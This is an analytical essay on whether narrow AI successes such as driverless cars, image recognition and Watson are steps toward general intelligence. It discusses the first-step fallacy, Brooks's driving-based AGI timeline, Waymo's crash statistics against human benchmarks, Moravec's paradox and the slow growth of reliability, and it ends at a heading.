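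Legg and Hutter could rightly reply that their formula supplies a principled weighting, but it gives chess and driving almost no weight, and few people who ask how capable a machine is want an answer on those terms. A better reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that some comparisons need no weights. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it comes out ahead on any sensible weighting. A leading language model is probably ahead of Watson in this way. But a dedicated chess engine still plays better chess than the language model, so comparing those two requires a decision about how much chess should count.

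Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence because they see no sharp break between narrow and general, but they accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with humans on almost any plausible measure. For more capable systems, they warn enthusiasts against inferring broad ability from an IQ test, and sceptics against inferring a lack of it from one ridiculous failure. However well a model does on general tests, anyone who wants to know whether it can do a certain job has to test it on that job, as Burnell and colleagues also advise.

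## Whether a narrow success is a step toward general intelligence

A general intelligence would have to be able to pick out a pedestrian, and some cars already can, so it seems natural to count those cars as progress toward AGI. Set out in full, the argument has three steps:

1. A narrow system does part of what a general system must do.
2. Such parts add up to general intelligence, or the methods behind them carry over to it.
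3. So each narrow success brings AGI nearer.

Premise 2 combines two claims that need different evidence. The methods could be useful even if combining the parts never produces general intelligence.

### Widening a driverless car

Some people in online discussions of narrow AI make the bold claim that AGI is more likely to come from adding abilities to a working driverless car than from a university project. A driverless car already combines perception, prediction, planning and control in one machine, and it operates in the real world, where its mistakes soon show. Its makers also have a commercial reason to keep extending its abilities, because a car that understands why its passengers are travelling can serve them better. Supporters add that evolution also built general intelligence by adding to specialised abilities. A spider has a few such abilities and a rat has more, and on this account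 the human brain is a fish's brain with many additions.

The commercial pressure is real, but a taxi company can respond to it more cheaply by recording where customers usually go, or reading the address from their phones, than by building a general model of what people want.

Abilities added one at a time are also hard to make work together. Engineers could give the machine modules for driving, walking and playing the guitar without making a conversation module any easier to write. The usual solution is to add a supervisor that decides which module should be in charge, but the supervisor then has the hardest task. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, report a talk by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". For Dennett, this meant choosing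 wisely among many rules of thumb when no single one is enough. A supervisor that could do this in any situation would already be most of a general intelligence, and the driving module would not help engineers build it.

A different weakness of the comparison with evolution is that none of our ancestors was narrow in the way a pedestrian detector is. Even a spider has to find food, avoid predators, mate and control eight legs. Evolution modified whole animals that could already do everything their lives demanded, and it never had to join specialized systems that had developed separately. Evolution does show that general intelligence can arise without a designer who understands it, but the process took hundreds of millions of years.

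### The first-step fallacy

The best-known objection to the argument comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes him in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Bar-Hillel complained that when AI researchers first got a computer to do something, they believed that only technical work remained. In his view, the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is "very much smaller than the next step", which is doing it well. Pedestrian detection fits this description. The Volvo S60 could brake for a pedestrian in 2010, and carmakers still struggle to make this work reliably at night.

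Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. He argued that calling something even an easy first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal. One of his examples was STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's 1960s program for solving algebra problems written in English. It split each sentence at words such as "times" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns and tried to solve the resulting equations, so it misread "the number of times I went to the movies" as one quantity multiplied by another. Bobrow still described STUDENT as a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. People can now communicate with language models in natural language, but these models use none of STUDENT's rules.

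In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Hubert Dreyfus compared AI's optimists to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing. He saw no reason to think that AI was even possible, and if it wasn't, it made no sense to speak of incremental progress toward it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeats a similar comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who described a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress toward landing on the moon. She lists Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as systems that people had hailed as steps toward general intelligence.

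A monkey that climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, but its height is a poor measure of progress toward a moon landing. Still, many biologists think that life in the trees helped give primates grasping hands and forward-facing eyes, which were useful to the people who later built rockets. Climbing may therefore have contributed to the moon landing, though nobody could have discovered this by measuring the tree. Similarly, a narrow AI system's score on its own task may be the least useful thing about it for anyone building a general one.

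### Words such as "sees" and "understands"

Premise 1 is appealing partly because of the word "see". A general system must see pedestrians, and people say that the car sees pedestrians, so the car seems to have one of the necessary parts. A more neutral description is that the car's software outputs a box and a score for parts of an image that resemble the ones people labelled "pedestrian" in training. Described this way, the software does much less than a driver, who may also notice that the pedestrian is drunk or is waiting for a friend across the road. This description also makes it less surprising that some cars failed to slow for a dummy in reflective strips.

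Mitchell calls such words "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for programmers' habit of naming a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understood. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. Yudkowsky proposed the same test for Cyc, with random strings replacing its English names.

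STUDENT shows how the confusion spreads. Bobrow carefully defined "understands", saying that a computer understood a subset of English if it accepted sentences from that subset and answered questions based on the information in them. Dreyfus pointed out that by this definition, a machine that was told "You are on" and answered "Yes" to "Are you on?" would understand English. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, wrote in Scientific American that STUDENT "understands English", without giving Bobrow's definition. Decades later, an IBM executive said that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, a misleading description of software that went on to have such trouble in medicine.

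Mitchell applies the same warning to tests. Researchers named language tests after reading comprehension and language understanding, and when programs scored higher than people, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were better than people at reading. But the tests covered only limited versions of these skills, and programs could do well on many of them by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

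Plain descriptions can mislead too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a "Redescription Fallacy", in which critics conclude that a system lacks some ability because they can describe its workings in modest terms, such as predicting the next word. A human brain also sounds unimpressive when described as cells passing chemicals to one another. Describing a program plainly removes a bad reason for believing that it understands, but finding out what it can do still takes experiments.

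### What a passed test reveals about the method

Passing a test, even a well-named one, does not show what method a system used. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, explains that it is a logical mistake to infer a general method from a pass. A system with a general method would pass, but a system without one can pass too, as Deep Blue showed by winning at chess.

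A puzzle that Roitblat discusses shows how different methods can give the same answer. A chequered board of 64 squares is missing two opposite corners, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the other 62 squares. One program might try every arrangement and report that none works. Another might use the fact that each domino covers one black square and one red one. The missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Both programs answer "no", but only the second could answer at once for a much larger board.

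Success is still evidence, and a simple formula gives its strength:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a general method passes ÷ chance that a test-specific method passes)

Passing a test is much stronger evidence that a system uses a general method when the test is unfamiliar than when developers have had years to prepare for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that before the test there is a 10% chance that the system uses a general method, and that a general method passes 90% of the time. If years of preparation let a test-specific method pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the method is general to only 11%. If the test is so unfamiliar that a test-specific method passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises that chance to 67%. Watson's victory is therefore weak evidence of generality, because its engineers had spent four years preparing for one quiz show.

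Roitblat also claims that current models can't achieve general intelligence because people do most of the work. He lists many human contributions, including the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problems and the prompt, but only one by the machine, the adjustment of the model's weights. Counting contributions is a poor way to divide the credit, because everything a model learns comes from adjusting those billions of weights. He also wrote that such models could not solve problems that require insight unless people had already published the answers. The later ARC-AGI-3 results make this harder to defend, because nobody had told the models the rules. His claim that people usually turn an untidy problem into a well-defined one before a machine starts work is more defensible, since even an ARC game gives the model a tidy grid and a short list of possible actions.

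### What image recognition passed on to general models

A narrow success can leave behind a finished system, a method, and the resources people gathered to build it, such as data, chips, money and skills. Image recognition is a good case for checking which of these carried over to today's general models.

*What Computers Can't Do* reports a common view at the time that further progress in games, translation and problem solving depended on a breakthrough in pattern recognition. Dreyfus doubted that computers could achieve this using lists of features. He argued that people recognise a new example by its resemblance to typical ones, and that for any list a programmer writes, somebody can invent an example that belongs to the category but matches nothing on the list.

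The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The network learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled images, so the result supports Dreyfus's doubts about handwritten lists but undermines his pessimism about machines. Within a few years, similar networks had transformed machine translation and the game of Go, much as the common view had predicted.

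The trained network itself was useful only for vision. Engineers often took a network trained on these photographs and trained it further to find pedestrians or tumours, which worked because detecting edges and textures helps with almost any picture. The network's weights were not useful for language models, so developers trained new networks on text.

The method travelled much further. The contest persuaded researchers that large neural networks, trained on a great deal of data with graphics processors, were worth the expense. Image recognition also supplied a solution to a problem with very deep networks. During training, the error signal passes back through the layers one by one, and each layer can weaken it. If each of 50 layers multiplies the signal by 0.8, only about one part in 70,000 reaches the first layer, which then learns almost nothing. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft gave the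 signal a shortcut by adding each block's input x to whatever the block computes:

output = x + f(x)

The signal can now travel back through the plain x without shrinking. The transformer design of language models uses the same shortcut, and its inventors first tested the design on translation, another narrow task. So the shortcut and the transformer, both essential parts of today's general models, came from work on narrow problems. This is the best evidence for the claim that methods carry over.

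Developers also discarded a good deal. Many later vision systems replaced the small sliding filters of convolutional networks with transformers, which treat patches of an image much like words. Fixed categories and hand labels also became less important. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP classified the contest's photographs about as accurately as a well-known earlier network, without training on its labelled examples.

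Pedestrian detection contributed very little to broader advances in AI. Its researchers mostly adopted methods developed on broader collections of images, as when they switched from edge histograms to neural networks. A product can therefore improve because of advances in AI without contributing much to them.

Resources also carried over. Sutskever went on to co-found OpenAI, and Karpathy left OpenAI to run Tesla's computer vision team for five years. The chips that trained the 2012 network had been built for video games. If attracting chips, money and talented people were enough to make something a step toward AGI, video games would be a step too. That may be true as economic history, but it doesn't support premise 1, because nobody thinks rendering game graphics is part of general intelligence.

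### From general models back to driving

Since about 2022, abilities have also moved from general models to narrow tasks. A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers like those a language model uses for words, so it can process pictures and text together. Google researchers adapted a CLIP-type model to draw boxes around whatever object a user names. Such a model can try to find wheelchairs from the word alone, whereas a conventional pedestrian detector would first need new labelled images of them.

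In 2024 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, described EMMA, a research model built from Google's general model Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and a written description of the route, and writes out the car's planned path and the positions of other road users as text. Waymo reported that training one model to plan, detect objects and map the road improved its results on all three tasks. This supports the idea that learning one task can help with others, although these three are closely related. Waymo also acknowledged serious limits. EMMA could process only a few frames at a time, did not use radar or laser sensors, and needed a lot of computing. Waymo has since said that its driving software includes a vision-language model trained with Gemini, intended for rare and confusing situations, and a faster component that combines data from all the sensors.

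*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, presents a model that produces written reasoning along with a planned path. NVIDIA reported that on difficult cases its plans were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version trained only to predict paths. The list of contributors suggests how much work was still needed beyond the general model. Some people led the hand-labelling of driving scenes or built tools for it. Others trained the vision component, selected driving data, supported the reinforcement learning or tested the model in a car.

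A driving system built from a general model doesn't necessarily make good use of that model's abilities. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* by interfering with the camera image. They used a driving model with 3 billion weights, adapted from the general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. It received one front-camera image and text giving the car's current state and its movements over the previous three seconds.

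In one test, the researchers compared the model's predicted path with the path a human driver had taken. Over the next three seconds, the prediction was off by an average of 31 centimetres with the camera image and 33 without it. A car usually keeps a similar speed and direction, so a model can predict most driving from recent motion alone. A good score on this test is therefore little evidence that the model uses the camera image.

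The other test put the model in control of a simulated car in dangerous situations, where carrying on as before leads to a crash.

| Change to the camera image | Safety score (higher is better) | Scenarios with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Removed | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Severely reduced in detail | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Large blocks rearranged at random | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Vision mattered more here. In one scenario the model slowed for a stationary vehicle when it had the image and drove on when it did not. But it collided in most scenarios even with a perfect image, and it did better with a scrambled one. The researchers suggest that the scrambled image made the model drive more cautiously. Some of the differences may also be chance, because the scores did not fall steadily as the researchers removed more visual information. He and colleagues tested only one fairly small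 model, so their results do not show how the larger systems at Waymo or NVIDIA behave.

All these projects started with a broad model and later specialised it for driving. This approach has so far attracted far more investment than the reverse, which is expanding a driving system into a general one.

### Whether language models refute Dreyfus and Mitchell

One answer is that narrow successes do lead toward general intelligence. Dreyfus called the enthusiasm for perceptrons, simple neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s, a perfect illustration of the first-step fallacy. Their inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, had announced in June 1963 that a machine able to type out any conversation it heard would be running by that autumn. It took about half a century longer, but phones now do this with far larger networks descended from the perceptron. Mitchell's list includes the description of GPT-3 as a "step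 toward general intelligence", but GPT-3's successors can do a much wider range of tasks with the same basic design. In both cases, later researchers built on the work that the critics had chosen as an example of the fallacy.

The other answer is that language models only narrow the critics' claim. Dreyfus mainly attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of following explicit rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later distinguished the school of AI built on this assumption from a rival school that modelled the brain and relied on learning and statistics, and the rival school produced language models. Dreyfus had already allowed, in a note in 1972, that a sufficiently complex neural network might learn. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data could produce understanding. In the talk that Millhouse and colleagues summarise, she argued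 only that advances in narrow AI may not apply to general AI.

Language models are also an odd example of a narrow success. Their training was broad from the start, even though predicting the next word sounds like one small task. The text they learn from covers law, cooking, chemistry and nearly everything else people write about. If generality came from this broad training, it did not come from combining narrow systems.

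*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) defends Dreyfus in a different way. It accepts that deep learning avoids the limits of fixed rules and that transformers can pick out what is relevant in a context, but objects that they do so by calculating how close things are in a mathematical space, without caring about any of them. This may be a real difference between machines and people. But the objection doesn't identify any task that such a machine must fail at, so no test result could count against it, and it doesn't help us judge how near AGI is.

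The second answer is right about the inference, and the first is right about some of the forecasts. Dreyfus's 2012 statement that there was no reason to think AI possible looks much less plausible now. Bar-Hillel's more modest point, that doing something a little is much easier than doing it well, still holds. A few successful first steps do not make it safe to assume that the next one will succeed, because STUDENT, Deep Blue and Watson looked just as promising to many people at the time. Nobody could have told from the first transformer's translation scores that its design would matter more than Watson's.

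### Successes that would be evidence of generality

Better evidence would come from watching what happens when a system takes up a new task. One thing to measure is how much its earlier learning helps:

saving = 1 − (practice needed by the experienced system ÷ practice needed by an untrained one)

Suppose a model that has learned to drive a car needs 100 hours to learn to operate a forklift, and an identical untrained model needs 1,000. Learning to drive has cut the training time by 90%. If both models needed 1,000 hours, learning to drive would not have helped, however well the model drove. A reduction is stronger evidence of progress toward general intelligence when the new task has little in common with the old one, so it would mean more if the driving model learned to plan a hospital's work rota faster than if it learned to operate a forklift faster.

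The amount of human work each new task requires also matters. Watson needed new components for a new kind of question, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few examples. This reduction in work is better evidence of growing generality than either system's score, though it doesn't measure how reliable the answers are.

Researchers should also check that a system succeeds for the right reason, as He and colleagues did by removing the camera image. If performance hardly changes without the information the task supposedly requires, the system is passing the test some other way. Researchers should also include problems on which the system's usual method fails, to see whether it detects the failure and tries another method, which is the ability Dennett had in mind. A car's emergency braking system would fail this last test because it can only brake, whereas a general system would sometimes have to work out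 that braking was the wrong response.

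## Whether a hard narrow problem shows that general intelligence is far off

XiXiDu's figures for Mobileye could suggest that AGI is far off. In 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, made a more explicit argument of this kind about driverless cars:

1. An AGI with human-level abilities could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. Driverless cars are 30 to 50 years away.
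3. So AGI is at least 30 to 50 years away.

Brooks took the dates from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project around the time it became Waymo and then ran Aurora, a driverless car company. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join ordinary traffic slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks gave this estimate a lot of weight because it came from someone who had spent ten years building the cars and wanted them to succeed.

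Brooks argued that AGI could not come before self-driving cars, because an AGI would be able to drive. He did not claim that a car needs general intelligence to drive. He thought driving was "a very low bound", meaning that AGI would probably take much longer. Counting from 2019, Urmson's range runs from 2049 to 2069, so Brooks thought even a survey that put AGI at around 2050 was optimistic. He also concluded that if AGI is so distant, nobody can yet say anything sensible about its dangers.

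### Whether an AGI would have to drive

Some definitions of AGI don't require the ability to drive. The levels of Morris and colleagues cover only non-physical tasks, and driving is not among the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score. Blind people can't drive, yet they have general intelligence. Brooks could answer that they can't drive because they lack sight, not intelligence, and that an AGI connected to cameras and a steering system would not have that limitation.

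But an AGI might be too slow to drive. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so if the system took three seconds to react, the car would travel 60 metres first. An AGI might also be too expensive. If it needed $200 of computing an hour, that would be a low price for a research scientist's work but far too much for a taxi driver's. AGI could therefore exist in data centres for some time before anyone used it to drive.

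The argument also has a problem with timing. An AGI that can do what engineers do could help them finish the driverless car, so there are two ways for the car to arrive:

date of driverless cars = the earlier of (date ordinary engineering succeeds, date AGI makes them possible)

Suppose ordinary engineering would take until 2055 to automate driving, but AGI arrives in 2040 and soon learns to drive. Brooks's first premise would still be true. To get a date for AGI from Urmson's estimate, he therefore also has to assume that AGI won't arrive first by some other route, which is close to what he set out to prove.

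The difficulty of driving is still some evidence about AGI. Driving is hard to automate because things happen on streets that nobody planned for, and a general system would have to cope with such events too. Brooks's argument is therefore a reason for caution in predicting when AGI will arrive, though it doesn't prove that AGI is far off.

### Whether Brooks was right about driverless cars

The answer depends on what counts as a driverless car. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car, which is what Brooks meant, would have no such limits, but none exists yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

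One of Brooks's readers collected interviews in which Urmson said he expected small deployments within five years, growing to tens of thousands of cars, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that the early cars would work only in limited areas, and that the world would not go from no such cars to tens of thousands in 2020 or 2021. He was right about that. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove only 74,000 driverless miles there that year. By September 2026 it had just over 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to the French technology site Clubic. Elon Musk had promised a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, and Brooks correctly predicted that there would be none on ordinary streets at that point.

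The reader still had a good point about the phase-in. Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so even if every new car drove itself starting tomorrow, replacing the old ones would take about 18 years. Even if driverless cars take 30 to 50 years to fill the roads, the technology could work much sooner, and Brooks needed an estimate of when it would work.

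He had set three conditions for a real driverless taxi: no safety driver, passengers from the public who pay and choose where to go, and streets shared with ordinary traffic. Waymo now meets all three inside its service areas, but not his further demand that passengers can go anywhere a normal taxi would take them.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than Waymo's benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance. They were in 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, with 7 compared with a predicted 93.

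To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police records from the counties where its cars operate. They count the passenger vehicles in injury crashes, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles drivers covered. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and they also count each Waymo car separately.

Next they correct for unreported crashes. American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 in total, and the benchmark rises by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% rather than 82%. The comparison for serious injuries and deaths, which shows a 95% reduction, does not use the correction.

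Finally, they adjust for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If people do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do four-fifths of their driving there, they should be compared with a human rate of 5.2.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, handles unreported crashes in the opposite way, by discarding Waymo's trivial ones. Until 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had not carried costly sensors and a company's name. Only 22% of 736 crashes, from several companies, would or might have been reported. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million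 miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's analysis: Waymo / benchmark | Difference | Reportable crashes per million miles, IIHS: Waymo / human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% fewer | 1.10 / 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% fewer | 1.56 / 2.40 | 35% fewer |
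| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% fewer | 1.16 / 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% fewer | 3.60 / 3.48 | 3% more |
| All areas | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% fewer | 1.28 / 4.06 | 68% fewer |

Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, in 555,000 miles, which is too few to justify alarm. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48% below the human one. The IIHS sample is also too small to show much about pedestrians. It contains one pedestrian crash, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from 97% below that of human drivers to 69% above it.

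Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends on the human benchmark used. Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably location, because IIHS counted the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's approach seems fairer for cars that drive mainly in the dense city, but it makes the result depend heavily on the company's own adjustment. Even against the IIHS figure, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco, though this is based on only five crashes.

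Critics also object to comparing self-driving cars with the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called the standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a car safe. The average is still the right comparison for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would prevent crashes, but not for deciding whether the car drives as well as a careful person could.

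Some objections are weaker. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that a higher share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, 41% against 27% for people. But taxis may work later, and nobody knows how many of each group's miles were at night. Almost half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could be hurt, but an empty car can still injure a pedestrian, and its airbags go off as usual. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% below Waymo's benchmark.

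Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on the streets where they operate, according to two methods with different weaknesses. Neither method covers freeways, and Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

### Chosen roads and human help

Those streets are part of the cars' operational design domain, which a company chooses partly to avoid conditions its cars handle badly. The cities in Waymo's safety figures get little snow. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could exclude freeways from the human data, but they couldn't account for every difference between the roads the two groups drove on.

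Slow streets also make it easier to deal with confusion. Brooks pointed out in 2019 that early driverless cars could stop whenever they did not know what to do. Stopping is often safe at 20 mph but dangerous on a freeway. Even on slow streets, a stopped car can block traffic. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that disabled Waymos probably contributed to huge traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July. A car that blocks a junction without hitting anything does not add to the crash rate.

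In an unusual situation, the cars' software can also contact a human agent, who gives it more information about the scene. Waymo calls this remote assistance and says that an outside audit found the cars to be autonomous by the industry's standards. That description is reasonable, because an agent who explains a blocked road is not steering the car. But Waymo's cars sometimes pass Dennett's test, of coping when no single rule is enough, with help from a person. The crash rate therefore measures the performance of the cars and their human helpers together.

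Freeways have given Waymo more trouble. It began offering freeway rides to the public at the end of 2025. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped these rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Some had entered the construction areas to avoid other hazards, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Waymo changed its software, tested it in simulation and resumed freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix.

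The changes did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state then called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from its freeways. Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

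Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day, once for the closed lanes and once because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind the second recall. An officer signalled a car to stop at a junction, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and hit another vehicle. A human driver would normally remember being told to wait.

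Brooks's readers disagreed about whether full autonomy requires AGI. One thought it would need "an almost complete AGI", but Brooks was unsure whether even Level 5 would. Waymo's cars can only drive, and they handle busy cities with occasional human help, so driving at that level does not require AGI. It is not yet clear whether the remaining cases do. To understand a police officer's gesture, a driver has to know what police officers are for, and the number of situations that require this sort of knowledge may be unlimited.

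### Driverless cars as a warning sign

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought fears about AI were exaggerated, used driverless cars in the opposite way to Brooks. In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he listed developments that would warn people that AGI was coming, like canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises them as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas. In a Winograd schema, a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Etzioni expected people to have ample time to prepare after one of these developments occurred.

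A good warning sign has to appear before AGI and rarely appear otherwise. Self-driving cars are doubtful on both counts. One participant in the discussion of Etzioni's article pointed out that a car hardly interacts with people or objects except to avoid hitting them, which makes driving a limited task that need not signal AGI. Waymo's first six years of public driverless service fit that view. If AGI comes from systems that learn mostly from text, it could also arrive before Level 5 cars do, and anyone waiting for the cars would get no warning.

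The signs did not appear together either. Language models had largely mastered Winograd schemas by the early 2020s, while fully self-driving cars still don't exist. A warning sign like this is useful only if people fix the standard in advance, and "fully" is open to interpretation. Someone in the same discussion thought the technology of the time could probably already drive as well as a teenager who is texting, and suspected that people would raise the standard whenever cars came close to meeting it.

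Another participant doubted that it made sense to wait for any sign. Suppose a student gets an assignment in August that is due in March, and decides to start when it snows. Snow means that March is nearer, but it doesn't help with the assignment, and the student may have too little time left to finish.

### Mathematics and Moravec's paradox

While driving remained incomplete, general models made rapid progress on work that most people find much harder. Tier 4 is the top level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch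 declared the tier saturated. During the same fourteen months, Waymo opened its freeway service, closed it and reopened it.

Coding advanced quickly too. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and the percentage is weak evidence of how much human checking the code needed.

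Many teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while very few people ever do research mathematics. If tasks had the same order of difficulty for machines as for people, machines would have mastered driving long before Tier 4. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that getting a computer to match an adult at draughts or an intelligence test was fairly easy, but giving it a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible. People now call this mismatch Moravec's paradox.

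Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the brain circuits involved so thoroughly that we use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we are bad at it, so it feels hard. This is a good explanation of why we misjudge difficulty, but a less convincing one of what is hard for machines, because a skill that evolution took a long time to refine may still have a simple engineering solution. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without the flapping wings that birds took millions of years to evolve.

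The supply of data and clear scores explains some cases better than the evolutionary age of a skill does. Vision is as ancient as Moravec said, but image recognition improved quickly once researchers had enough labelled photographs. Automatic checking of answers has also helped with mathematics. Driving data covers ordinary traffic well but includes very little about a police officer who disappears behind a lorry. Waymo's remaining failures also seem to come less from problems with sight and movement than from misunderstanding closed lanes and police signals.

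Moravec's paradox may also partly reflect selective attention. We notice the tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, and overlook those that are easy for both, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting the stock market. This makes the pattern look like a law. So the paradox is still a good warning against judging a machine by how hard its task feels to us, but it is a poor guide to which task machines will master next.

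Brooks has a good reply to the progress in mathematics. If AGI must do everything people can, it arrives only when machines have acquired the last of those abilities, so success at mathematics can't make up for a failure to drive. That would defend his date for AGI on this demanding definition, but it doesn't support his further conclusion that discussion of the dangers can wait. The intelligence explosion that worried the Singularity Institute starts with a machine that is good at AI research, and such a machine would not need to be able to drive.

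### The slow gain of reliability

Brooks gave a second reason for the delay of driverless cars when a Tesla owner offered him a ride on a motorway. He replied that he already knew how well the cars drove on average, and that rare cases were holding up deployment.

This gap can be large. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 reported crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. A car that completed 99.99% of its miles without a crash would crash every 10,000 miles, about 25 times as often, yet nearly everyone who tried it would have a ride without a crash.

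Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's computer vision team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had a faultless demonstration ride in one of Waymo's early cars in about 2014, six years before the public service opened in Phoenix. A demonstration shows that something works perhaps 90% of the time. In his experience, each further nine, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. His team gained two or three nines in five years. He expected AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to improve in the same gradual way, and put AGI about a decade away.

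Long tasks make the comparison plausible, because an agent can be very reliable at each step and still be too unreliable for the whole task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it will succeed at a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time.

But an agent can often try again, whereas a car gets only one attempt at each junction. Suppose an agent writes a correct program half the time, and a reliable test shows which attempts work. If its errors are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one correct program 99.9% of the time. That adds about three nines of reliability without improving the agent. Karpathy's comparison should therefore hold best where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, as in medicine or software that handles private data. It should hold less well for mathematics with computer-checkable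 proofs, where progress has been much faster.

### What missed forecasts prove

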